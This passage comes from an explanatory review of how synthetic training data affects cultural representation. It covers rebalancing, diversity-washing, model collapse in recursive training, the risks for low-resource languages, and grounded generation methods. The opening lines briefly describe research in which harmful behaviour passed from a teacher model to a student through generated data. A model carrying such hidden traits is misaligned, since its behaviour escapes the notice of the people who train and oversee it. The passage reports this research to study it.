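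*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied the transfer of harmful behaviour instead of favourite animals. Transfer was strongest when the training text came from the teacher's own model family, but remained substantial with text from other models. However, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Ordinary synthetic data contains only the tokens the generator chose, so it gives the student much less information about the generator.

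None of these experiments planted a cultural value, so it is uncertain whether one could spread in the same way. For now, the biases that people can find by reading and counting seem more pressing, especially since a developer may accidentally remove hidden biases by changing the training method.

### Using generated data to restore balance

Developers can also use generated data to correct an imbalance by requesting more of whatever is missing. Bringing the dialect in the batch back from 2.0% to 5% would take about 230 more dialogues. If the same judge and filter kept only 29% of the new dialect dialogues (half of 58%), the generator would have to write about 800. Generating that many costs little, but the dialogues that pass would tend to be the ones closest to mainstream English, so the dialect in the data would become milder even as its share returned to 5%.

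*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that rebalancing can work for classification. The researchers trained a small model to recognise seven categories of emotion in social media comments. Generated comments were about as useful as human ones and often improved results for the rarer categories. A mixture of the two did best. These "minority classes" are rare emotions, not minority groups, so the result provides little evidence about representation.

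*PersonaHate* makes the stronger case for synthetic data, because its balanced synthetic training set made a model better at detecting hate speech. But a classifier only needs enough examples to recognise attacks on each group. It does not have to represent the group's own views, a harder task that balancing the number of examples per group does not solve.

### Diversity-washing and consent

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) uses the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that appears to answer valid criticism of a dataset's make-up but does so only superficially. Whitney and Norman became concerned about this while using generated faces to evaluate a facial recognition system. A developer can easily request more faces of any kind, but much of the variety in real faces comes from cultural practices that are hard to quantify. Good results on generated faces could then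 help to justify a system that still misidentifies real people.

The same could happen with text. A company could publish equal numbers of generated dialogues for 50 ethnic groups, and its table of groups would look more balanced than that of most human datasets, even if every dialogue had the flattened, outsider's view of those groups that Wang and colleagues found.

Whitney and Norman's other concern is consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, and its cases have centred on the lack of consent. Illinois also requires written consent for biometric data, and people sued IBM under that law for using their publicly available photographs in a dataset called "Diversity in Faces". People who learn that a company has misused their data can therefore prompt enforcement, although usually only after the misuse has occurred.

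A generated face or dialogue does not correspond to one real person who could complain, but the generator learned from real people's data, and the finished system will still affect people. Whitney and Norman argue that separating data from both groups gives more power to the companies that build the models. They support this argument about incentives and law with cases, but do not measure how often companies use synthetic data to avoid asking for consent.

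Disclosure would make diversity-washing easier to detect. Whitney and Norman point to proposals for documenting every stage of a dataset's development, and Sahu and colleagues note that dataset documentation typically leaves out which cultures and places the data cover. For synthetic data, a useful record would list the generator, the judge and the filters, along with the number of items for each group before and after every step. In the example above, it would show that 355 of the 500 dialogues in the dialect never reached the student.

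Such a record would not show whether anyone had agreed to the use of their words. Whitney and Norman accept that synthetic data could respect consent if the generator worked from real data whose subjects had properly agreed to that use. Developers would then have to ask people for permission before generating data that represents them, and accept that some will refuse.

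## What is lost when models train on earlier models' output

A developer can document one dataset, but generated text also ends up on the web, where later developers collect it along with human writing. Their models then learn partly from earlier models' output and generate text that the next developer may collect. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the resulting loss of variety and quality.

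### Losing a custom by chance

Some loss would occur even with an ideal generator that copied the proportions in its training data exactly. Suppose that a share p of the human texts describe a certain custom. Each generated text leaves it out with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of n generated texts leave it out is

(1 − p)^n

If one human text in 1,000 describes a custom and a model generates 1,000 texts that mention it at the same rate, the chance that none of them describes it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model can't learn about the custom if it is trained only on the generated texts.

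Each further round adds to the risk. In this table, every new model learns only from 1,000 texts by the previous one and copies their proportions exactly:

| Human texts describing the custom, out of 1,000 | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 50 | Almost never | Almost never | Under 0.1% |

The regional rite in the earlier wedding example has 50 descriptions, so it would survive this process for a long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus. A larger corpus therefore protects a custom only if it contains more descriptions of that custom. If one text in a billion mentions the custom, a set of a billion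 generated texts still has about a 37% chance of omitting it.

Real models do not copy proportions this exactly. A model might describe a custom that is rare in its training data by drawing on related texts, or it might learn nothing from a single mention. The calculation shows how chance alone can remove something, but it does not predict what a real model will lose.

Chance does not favour common customs on average, because a rare custom usually disappears but tends to become more common in the runs where it survives. Preference tuning does favour common customs. In the earlier example, tuning squared the shares of three wedding customs, turning 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. If the next model learns only from that output and is tuned the same way, the shares become 94%, 6% and 0.07%. A set of 1,000 texts would then miss the rarest custom about 48% of the time, whereas chance alone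 would almost never remove a 10% custom in two rounds.

Generating more text reduces the losses due to chance but not the sharpening. The example is harsh because it assumes the same strong bias in both rounds and no human text in the second. Any human text in the mixture would slow the decline.

### Nine rounds of Wikipedia

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens, the model wrote the next 64, producing a dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine rounds.

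One of the prompts was about the masons who built English church towers. The model trained on the real articles continued writing about church architecture, though it confused its dates. The fifth model in the chain listed languages, including English and Kyrgyz. The ninth described jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Models trained on earlier models' output became clearly worse at predicting real Wikipedia text when later rounds of training included none of the original data, but only slightly worse when every round included a random 10% of it. The models that kept the 10% also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

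A growing share of the generated text was highly probable under the first model, which fits the loss of the tail. But there was also a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced, such as the jackrabbits. These accumulated errors gave the later models a tail of their own, and a simple measure of variety could count them as diversity.

The models also generated their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, rather than by random sampling. The experiment therefore combined losses from chance with a kind of sharpening towards probable text. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter to marginalised groups, but in their language experiment they did not count how often any group, dialect or subject appeared.

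### Keeping the old data

A developer would not normally delete all the human text after training a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models only on the previous model's output and others on the original data plus everything generated since. The original data was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and the models had 9 million to 125 million parameters. Models trained only on the previous model's output got worse at predicting held-out stories with each round, while those trained on the accumulated data did as well as before or better.

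Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, so the researchers ran a version in which the generated dataset grew at the same rate but replaced all the earlier data. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The benefit therefore came both from keeping the earlier data and from having more data overall.

A simple mathematical model, linear regression, helps to explain the difference. Count the error from the first round as one unit. The total error after ten rounds is then:

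| What each model trains on | Sum | Total after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated data | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 | Grows steadily |
| Only the latest generated data, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 2.9 | Grows slowly without limit |
| All data so far | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.5 | Never exceeds about 1.64 |

In the last row, new errors matter less each time because the new data makes up a smaller share of the whole.

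This is good evidence that accumulation prevents runaway growth in the average error, but much weaker evidence about what happens to rare customs. Suppose a collection starts with 1,000 human texts, one of which describes a rare custom, and gains 1,000 generated texts in each of ten rounds. If none of the generated texts mentions the custom, the original description is still available to anyone who looks for it, but it is now one text in 11,000. A developer who trains on a random 1,000 texts from the collection will miss it 91% of the time.

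The language experiments could not have detected such a loss, because they measured only the average error. Their "original" data, TinyStories, was also synthetic and a poor source of rare forms, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it at a kindergarten reading level.

The researchers also trained a series of image generators on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces. When they replaced the earlier training data with each generator's output, the faces eventually all looked the same. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the generators still produced men and women but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. An average could stay stable despite this kind of loss. The evidence is only suggestive, because the generators were of a simple type and the researchers looked at sample pictures rather than counting how often such details appeared.

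### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that public alarm about model collapse is based on a misreading of the research. They examined 28 publications and found eight definitions of the term, including any increase in average error, an unlimited increase in error, the loss of nearly all variety, the disappearance of rare data and the appearance of invented data. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study.

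Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment on generated faces, a measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to experiments that throw away all earlier data, since developers don't delete existing web data after training a model. They estimate that a process like the one in the first table would take time proportional to the number of data points multiplied by the entropy, a measure of how varied the data is, to reduce all text to a single repeated item. For a collection as large as the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

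That estimate is reassuring about total collapse but not about the loss of rare data. In the same simple process, a custom described only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the collection is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect average performance to hold up, but they forecast that some rare real data will disappear and that subgroups will often bear much of the harm. They say it is unclear how much will disappear and how quickly, and that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet connected the loss of rare data to how data accumulate. Even the most favourable results about accumulation therefore do not settle whether rare customs will survive, which matters most for cultural fidelity.

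### Groups that shrink

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) measured what happens to groups, though with images rather than text. They trained a series of generators on one another's images, and trained classifiers on labels assigned by earlier classifiers. A fairness feedback loop arises when a model's errors enter the data as if they were correct, and later models learn and repeat them.

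The results varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | What happened when all the training data was synthetic |
|---|---|
| CelebA (faces, grouped by gender) | The minoritised group's share fell to 0% |
| ColoredSVHN (house numbers, in two artificial colour groups) | Majority-group images with the favoured label came to make up about 60% |
| ColoredMNIST (handwritten digits, in two artificial colour groups) | The groups stayed fairly balanced, but one label took over |
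| FairFace (faces, grouped by race and age) | The groups stayed balanced, but the images deteriorated badly |

Neither gender is rare in CelebA, so chance alone could not have removed one of them in fewer than ten rounds, and the generators must have favoured one kind of face. With FairFace, the proportions stayed right but the pictures became useless, which a developer who counted only the groups would have missed. In a related experiment, even the first generator trained on FairFace failed to produce adequate images of most races, although the dataset is fairly balanced by race.

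The decline can also be hard to detect using data from within the loop. When Wyllie and colleagues compared a classifier in one of these chains with its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair. They could see the decline only by comparing it with the original data. The same could happen to a developer who tests a language model on questions that an earlier model wrote.

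Replacing half the synthetic data with real data greatly slowed the losses. But the researchers simulated how real data could become less representative. If a system works badly for a group, its members may stop using it, and the developer will then collect less data from them. In that case, fresh human data would help less than one would expect from its quantity.

Wyllie and colleagues also tried to restore balance by choosing training examples to fill equal quotas for each group and label. This generally improved representation, especially when they applied it to the generators. But it reused the few surviving images of small groups more often, which could expose them to more rounds of distortion. The researchers describe the fully synthetic setting as a worst case because each model trained only on its immediate predecessor's output.

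### Nurses and professors

A more recent experiment with text gives a less dramatic result. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions, and then on biographies it generated itself. In one setting, called "endings" below, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote whole new ones after seeing three real examples.

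To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and two professions to choose between, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. When the model was trained on the human biographies, the typical gap across professions was 13.2 percentage points.

| Further training | Gap after 1 more round | Gap after 5 more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Endings, continuing with the same model | 15.8 | 19.4 |
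| New biographies, continuing with the same model | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Endings, restarting the model each round | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, restarting the model each round | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 (after 4) |

The human-only row rules out repeated training as the cause. In the first setting, the gap in favour of female nurses grew from about 9 points to 43, and the gap in favour of male professors grew from 22 to 31. The synthetic data strengthened associations the model already had.

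In the second row, the gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds and then fell back. The fall does not mean the model had become fair, because a model that no longer distinguishes between people can also have a small gap. By the fifth round, it scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test, about what guessing would achieve, and had become worse at recognising professions overall.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, because with generated endings the gap widened while the general knowledge score barely moved, from 42.1% to 42.0%. Later rounds are less clear, because that score also fell to 34.6% with human data alone. The gaps for single professions also varied widely between rounds. The gap for physicians went from 15 points to 44 in the fourth round and 12 in the fifth, so differences of a few points may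 be noise.

The study covers one small model, one language and two genders. But the model became more biased even though both groups remained in the data, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with biographies.

### Why smaller languages may be affected first

In a later paper also titled *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse would affect low-resource communities first. They count a community as low-resource if it has little data online or lacks the money or computing power to collect data and train models.

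Suppose that people have written a million web pages in one language and 10,000 in another, and that speakers of each now publish 10,000 generated pages. Generated text then makes up about 1% of the first collection and 50% of the second. Jarvis and colleagues think something like this is plausible because the amount of generated text may come to depend on how many people speak a language, while the amount of human text online depends more on wealth. If people instead generate text in proportion to what already exists in each language, its share will be similar in all of them.

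A poor community may be unable to afford the obvious remedy, which is to collect more human text. It could try to filter out generated text, but detectors may mistake unusual human writing for machine output. It could also publish generated text in its own language so that the language does not fall further behind in mixed datasets. Jarvis and colleagues describe this as communities having to poison their own data to stay visible, though they accept that it may be better than letting the language become even rarer in the data.

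This reasoning addresses the point about trillions of models, which depends on having a huge collection. But there is little direct evidence. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were, then added generated sentences and measured again. The languages moved closer together on this measure, with Swedish and Polish moving most. However, neither language is short of digital text, and GPT-2 is an old, mainly English model. The researchers call the result preliminary.

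They also use a theoretical model in which cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as much human data, but 100 times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic. This estimate looks too pessimistic for well-made synthetic text. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, models trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss several times faster than models trained on web text alone.

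Jarvis and colleagues concede that models may stabilise after some rounds of training and that the most extreme collapses come from small datasets. They also concede that collapse may be a symptom of the resource gap between communities, not a cause of it. If so, preventing collapse would leave most of the inequality in place.

Some narrowing may be useful. In experiments on "iterated learning", each participant learns an artificial language from the previous participant and teaches it to the next. The language becomes more regular and easier to learn, as real languages may have. But it can also lose the ability to express distinctions unless something forces speakers to keep them. People keep such distinctions in daily life because they need to tell one rite or relative from another. Training on earlier models' output doesn't create a similar pressure unless someone builds it in.

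### Translated pages and borrowed phrases

The laboratory experiments all use chains of models that researchers set up deliberately, but machine translation has been adding generated text to the data for low-resource languages for years. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages and concluded that machine translations make up a large share of all web text in low-resource languages. Much of this translated text seems to come from low-quality English pages that people translate in bulk, probably for advertising revenue.

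Wikipedia, often one of the largest sources of text in a small language, also contains machine-translated text. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025) reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Greenlandic edition, people who did not speak the language had written nearly all the articles.

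Such pages can create a loop in which a translation system learns from them, repeats their mistakes in new articles, and so gives the next system more mistakes to learn from. In a small language, conditions can come close to those in the replacement experiments even though nobody deletes any data, because there is so little human text to accumulate.

The cultural loss differs from the loss in the sampling calculation. Translations keep the subjects of the source text, so local subjects become rarer even if every sentence is correct. The evidence shows that translated text is common, but not how much it has harmed later models.

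AI can also change the text that people write themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on culturally familiar subjects, such as food and festivals, some with a model's suggestions as they typed and some without. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles, changing how they described their own culture as well as their choice of words. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians.

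Peter and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which models make their users' writing more alike and then learn from that writing. They cite research on each half of the loop but did not test the whole loop. Agarwal and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' texts either, and a short writing task cannot show whether people's style changes permanently. Still, their result weakens the assumption that new human text will always restore what generated text leaves out. Human writing influenced by models would also be hard to filter out of training data, because a person did write it.

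Developers could rely on text written before people used language models, but it would lack newer customs and expressions. For example, a collection that ended too early would include the coins and sweets at a Sundanese wedding but not the more recent custom of door prizes. Jarvis and colleagues warn of "value-lock", in which models keep repeating established views while new terms and movements have difficulty entering the data.

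## Generating data from local sources and with local people

Developers can add new material to synthetic data by giving the model sources to write from, such as local articles, word lists or people's own accounts. Researchers call this grounding. It lets the model write about a custom that is rare in its training data, as long as a source describes it.

### Instructions written from Wikipedia

Updesh is an instruction dataset of 9.5 million items in 13 Indian languages and English, but only 2.15 million come from Wikipedia pages. The other 7.3 million teach reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B translated most of these from English, because arithmetic and logic were assumed to depend little on culture.

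For the Wikipedia part, Chitale and colleagues gave another large model, Qwen3-235B, pages in the target language. For some tasks, the model wrote a question about the page and then answered it. For creative writing, it turned the facts into a story and then wrote a request that could have prompted it. The researchers also searched Wikipedia's categories on the culture of India and its states, and sampled 26,800 entries on subjects such as festivals, food and architecture. These produced about 374,000 questions (4% of the dataset), or roughly one per entry in each language, so an article on a regional rite would lead to about 14 questions based on the same account.

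Native speakers gave the lowest mark in only 27 of 10,000 ratings, which is good evidence that the text is usable. But they gave nearly everything full marks, and all 15 had university degrees, so the ratings cannot show what a villager would find missing.

Chitale and colleagues then trained two student models on Updesh and on three other multilingual datasets. The first two tests in this table measure accuracy, and the third measures how closely translations and summaries match reference texts. All scores are out of 100.

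| Student and test | Before training | Best of the other three datasets | Updesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, understanding | 29.3 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, regional knowledge | 24.9 | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation and summaries | 8.9 | 23.8 | 36.4 |
| Phi-4, understanding | 53.2 | 54.4 | 56.6 |
| Phi-4, regional knowledge | 45.5 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Phi-4, translation and summaries | 34.2 | 24.5 | 36.6 |

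Models trained on Updesh did best at generating text, but neither Llama nor Phi-4 scored highest on regional knowledge when trained on it. Of the four datasets, Updesh gave Llama the lowest score on that test, and Bactrian-X, which consists of translated English instructions, gave it the highest. Training Phi-4 on Updesh raised its reading comprehension score by 20 points and its regional knowledge score by less than 2, and lowered a trivia score by 8. The models seem to have learned more about handling Indian languages and answering from a passage than about local facts.

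The benefit also varied by language. Phi-4's generation score rose from 25.4 to 32.6 in Assamese and from 27.4 to 33.6 in Odia, but fell from 46.3 to 40.4 in Hindi, which the model already handled well. An earlier version of the study, *The role of synthetic data in Multilingual, Multi-cultural AI systems*, reported the largest relative gains in low- and medium-resource languages.

Phi-4 got a generation score of 32.0 when trained on only the Wikipedia part of the dataset, 1.8 when trained on only the much larger translated part, and 32.7 when trained on the full dataset. Chitale and colleagues conclude that generating data from local text works better than simple translation. But the generation score measures translation and summarisation, and only the Wikipedia part includes practice in these tasks. The difference in scores could therefore come from the tasks, the source text, or both.

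### A pretraining corpus for ten languages

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues at Krutrim, an Indian AI company, used grounding on a far larger scale in *BhashaKritika* (2025). They generated about 540 billion tokens of pretraining text in ten Indian languages. Native-language raters compared several models, and the researchers chose which to use for each language. The chosen models then turned web pages into textbook chapters, blog posts, stories and other forms.

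| Source material | Tokens after filtering | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 383 billion | 70% |
| Web pages in Indian languages | 63 billion | 12% |
| Translated English synthetic text | 55 billion | 10% |
| Personas | 37 billion | 7% |
| Mathematics problems | 5 billion | 1% |
| Web searches on missing Indian topics | 0.13 billion | 0.02% |

About 80% of the corpus therefore started from English text. Some of this text came from pages about India, which the researchers found with a classifier, but an English page about India may be written by and for different people than a Tamil one.

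The last row shows the most direct attempt to reach the tail. Manoj and colleagues collected more than 10,000 topics from Wikipedia's category for India and removed those that resembled text they had already generated. They then searched the web for the remaining topics and had models write from the results. This addresses a generator's tendency to repeat the same subjects, but the method supplied only about one token in 4,000.

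Their smaller experiments support using local sources. When the prompt was in English, replacing an English source document with its Indian-language equivalent reduced the share of rejected texts in all eight languages tested. In Punjabi, for example, rejections fell from 8.0% to 5.0%. When the prompt was also in the local language, rejections rose in five of the eight.

Personas worked less well when combined with documents. The filters rejected 1.9% of texts written from an English persona alone, 3.5% when the persona came with a related document and 14.4% when the document was random. Texts written from personas in Indian languages had the lowest rejection rate, 1.5%. The filters check for the wrong language, repetition and poor fluency, among other faults, so a low rejection rate does not mean the text represents anyone well.

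The researchers did check the Hindi text for stereotypes, by training word embeddings on it and measuring whether words for one group lay closer to favourable words than words for another did. Caste bias was strongest in the texts written from personas. Rewriting source pages as textbook-style text lowered the measure of religious bias from 1.43 to 1.14, so much of the bias remained. The researchers also tried replacing biased passages with ones that reversed the stereotype, associating Islam with good qualities and Hinduism with bad ones. This used one prejudice to offset another, and it lowered the measure only from 1.34 to 1.29.

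To test BhashaKritika as training data, Manoj and colleagues trained a small pretrained model on another 50 billion tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages. Using BhashaKritika instead of web text for that 30% made little difference on most tests. On the Indian-language tests, two scores rose by more than a point, two fell by 3 to 5 points and two barely changed.

A second experiment simulated a data shortage by training a model from scratch on 15 billion tokens of Indian-language web text, then either repeating that text or adding synthetic text. The final scores were again similar, but both models scored close to chance on every test. On a test with two options, for example, they scored 50.9% and 51.2%. The second experiment therefore shows very little, but the first is reasonable evidence that this corpus can replace web text for general purposes.

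### Personas from national statistics

Developers can also base the imaginary people in a dataset on official statistics. For Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA uses such statistics to choose combinations of age, sex, region, job and other traits, and a language model then writes a description of each person. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection now has ten regional datasets and that NVIDIA has used it to train its own models. When NVIDIA released *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025), it described the dataset as capturing Japan's "demographic, geographic, and cultural spectrum".

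Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, independently tested the Korean set by comparing a million personas with Korean statistics. The shares of men and women matched almost perfectly, the average error for provinces was 0.06 percentage points, and ages were also close. Combinations of traits matched the statistics much less closely.

| Group | Korean reference figure | Personas |
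|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 10% | 29% |
| Women among managers | 19% | 40% |
| Women among clerical workers | 53% | 41% |
| Education graduates who work in professional jobs | 83% | 40% |
| Young men on active military service | 26–29% | 1% |

The graduate figure comes from a 2018 survey of a narrower group, and the military figures cover slightly different ages, but gaps this large are unlikely to disappear with a better comparison.

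Synthetic data can match population totals and still get the combinations of traits wrong. Suppose half of all adults are women and 10% of adults operate machines, but only one operator in ten is a woman. Women operators then make up 1% of adults and men operators 9%. If a program draws sex and job separately, each group makes up 5%. Both totals are still correct, but there are five times as many women operators as there should be. The Korean set falls between drawing traits separately and reproducing their real combinations. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's job independently of each other.

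Names matched the real population much better, probably because NVIDIA used statistics that link them to sex and year of birth. Older personas had old-fashioned names and younger ones had modern names. Bae also checked the datasets for six other countries. In the US dataset, the share of women among construction labourers was nearly 47 percentage points too high, while no occupation group in the French dataset passed the threshold for a serious mismatch. The countries classify jobs differently, so these results cannot be used to rank the datasets.

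One remedy is to start from individual records. *PERSONA* (2024) used real people's responses to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey because standard census data show little about how traits combine. The researchers still had GPT-4 remove about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent, and they found personal quirks difficult to generate. Official figures can also conflict. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that Korea's census and its register of residents count people differently, and that the population keeps changing after a dataset's release.

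Accurate statistics would correct which people appear in synthetic data, but the model would still write what they think and do. It could give a Korean machine operator the right demographic details and still describe the operator's life as an outsider imagines it.

### Searching for culture before writing about it

Statistics don't describe customs, so other methods first retrieve text about them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba began *CultureSynth* with a list of subjects so that the generator could not choose only familiar ones. They merged five library classification systems, including a Chinese and a Japanese one, into 12 broad topics and 130 narrower ones. GPT-4, prompted to act as a local expert, then suggested more than 1,000 keywords for each of seven languages. They found that GPT-4 gave more local answers when the prompt included "Please don't be lazy".

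For each keyword, a program retrieved pages from sources such as Wikipedia in English and the target language, and a model discarded pages without relevant cultural content. Models then extracted facts from the remaining pages, turned each fact into a question and wrote a detailed answer. This produced 19,360 question-answer pairs.

Two native speakers per language checked a sample of 120 question-answer pairs. They accepted 99% of the answers and considered 84% of the questions culturally relevant, though only 67% of those in Korean. A single culture-specific element was enough for a question to count as relevant, and the checkers judged the answers against the same kind of reference text the model had used. The method is good at producing factual questions across many subjects. Its developers used the questions mainly as a benchmark, so they did not show what a model trained on them would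 learn.

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureManager, which generates training data for a particular task. It gives GPT-4o a few unlabelled examples of, say, Turkish messages that might be abusive, and GPT-4o writes web searches about what counts as abuse in Turkey. GPT-4o then turns the resulting pages into labelled examples in the same format, about 1,000 for each culture. Each culture gets its own LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the student, so that one culture's norms do not overwrite another's. The student selects an adapter for each text.

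Across two tasks per culture, this method had the best average score in Turkish, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic, though its lead in Arabic was only half a point. In Spanish, it narrowly lost to training on the tasks' own data. Its clearest lead on a single task was in Chinese spam detection, where it scored 64 out of 100 and the next best method scored 55. Recognising spam takes some local knowledge, but it is not a strong test of cultural understanding.

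### Rehearsing conversations

A student model can learn facts about a custom without learning how to behave. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to teach behaviour through role play. GPT-4 adapted existing social scenes to different cultures, such as by renaming Anthony as Kenji or replacing a London bar with a teahouse in Suzhou. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then played the characters, each with a private goal. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations, and a model labelled the intention behind each turn, such as showing humility to someone of higher status. The student models learned to continue the conversations and explain the intentions.

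Liu and colleagues had seven student models answer 44 questions from the World Values Survey as people from five countries. They measured the gap between the models' answers and those of real people, where 0 means no gap. The gap shrank for six of the seven models, but usually not by much. It fell from 0.60 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed for Mistral, and rose slightly for the largest Qwen model.

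This is the only method here aimed mainly at conduct, but it involved no local people. Swapping names and places is templated localization, and a model supplied the customs in the conversations. The prompts also included a well-known map of cultural values that summarises World Values Survey results, so some of the improvement may come from giving the generator a summary of the answers it would help students match.

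### Dictionaries for languages with little text

The retrieval methods can't work in a language with almost no text to retrieve. Sinanta and colleagues note that Wikipedia and Common Crawl contain text in only about 4% of the world's languages, while dictionaries and word lists cover about 70%. Their method uses these dictionaries and word lists. One native speaker per language also wrote 40 sentences and five paragraphs.

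For each new text, a program chose three of these examples and 300 dictionary words, 30 of them very common and the rest related to a topic such as food or family. The model then wrote something using whichever words fitted. Native speakers rated the fluency of the paragraphs from 1 to 5:

| Language | Topic only | With examples | With examples and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitu | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
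| Acehnese | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Vietnamese | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The dictionary helped most in languages where the models were weakest, and a list of only 1,347 words clearly improved results in Hitu. In Vietnamese it made results worse, because it included unusual words and lacked some everyday ones. An automatic judge could not replace the native speakers because it rated Hitu texts 1.2 points too high on average.

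The design has a cultural weakness that would not show up in fluency ratings. Hitu has no reliable word counts, so the program estimates how common a word is from its English equivalent, and leaves out any word whose equivalent has no recorded frequency. It would therefore rarely offer a word for a local rite that has no common English name. The topics were also the same for every language, and included gaming, fashion and pets.

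### What people contribute

These methods divide the work between people and models in different ways:

| Method | People's contribution | The model's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Updesh | Wikipedia articles; ratings of a sample | Questions, stories and answers |
| CultureSynth | Library categories and reference pages; checks of a sample | Keywords, questions and answers |
| Role play | Earlier social scenes and research on values | Adapted scenes, both speakers and filtering |
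| Vocabulary method | Dictionaries and 45 short texts per language | New sentences and paragraphs |

In most of these projects, local people supplied the sources or checked the results but did not decide which customs to include. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) let local people choose what to include in part of SCALE, a collection of names of cultural items, such as dishes and festivals, from 29 countries. Most of the names came from the public database Wikidata or from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggested additions to a list of known items. As a result, landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the data.

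The researchers then asked people in nine countries about food, clothing and festivals. Their answers added about 200 items per topic that the automatic methods had missed, which is direct evidence that a model and a large database still leave out things local people know. But the items are only names, so someone would have to explain how people use them before a generator could write about them accurately.

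SCALE's rule for accepting the model's suggestions also helps keep lesser-known items. Three local people checked the 30% of items with the lowest web popularity, and the researchers kept an item if at least one person recognised it as valid. If only 20% of a country's people know a regional dish, the chance that at least one of three knows it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, while the chance that at least two do is only 10%. But accepting items on one person's approval also lets in more mistakes. If each person wrongly accepts 5% of invented dishes, 14% of them will pass when one approval is enough, compared with less than 1% when two are required.

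Models do most of the writing because paying people to write is expensive. At about a dollar per question, the price in the Indonesian study described earlier, the 2.15 million items in the Wikipedia part of Updesh would cost more than $2 million. Chitale and colleagues paid raters $2 per item, so rating all of those items would cost over $4 million. It may make more sense to pay people to provide new facts and accounts and to check the texts most likely to be wrong.

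People write the prompts in collections such as the Aya Dataset and PRISM, which gives them far more control over the subjects. These collections also have limits. PRISM, for example, recruited its participants through an English-speaking platform. The "Aya Collection" adds a large amount of templated and machine-translated text to the volunteers' work, so Updesh's better results don't show that it beats data written by people. No study here trained one student model on grounded synthetic text and another on the same amount of new writing by native speakers.

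### What the sources leave out

What a grounded generator produces depends on who wrote its sources. Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia may cover urban practices better than rural or minority ones. In some small languages, many Wikipedia articles are uncorrected machine translations, so a page in the right language is not always a local source. Practices that people pass on by speaking or doing may have no page. Developers could record and transcribe people's accounts, with their permission, but grounded generation methods mostly start from existing text.

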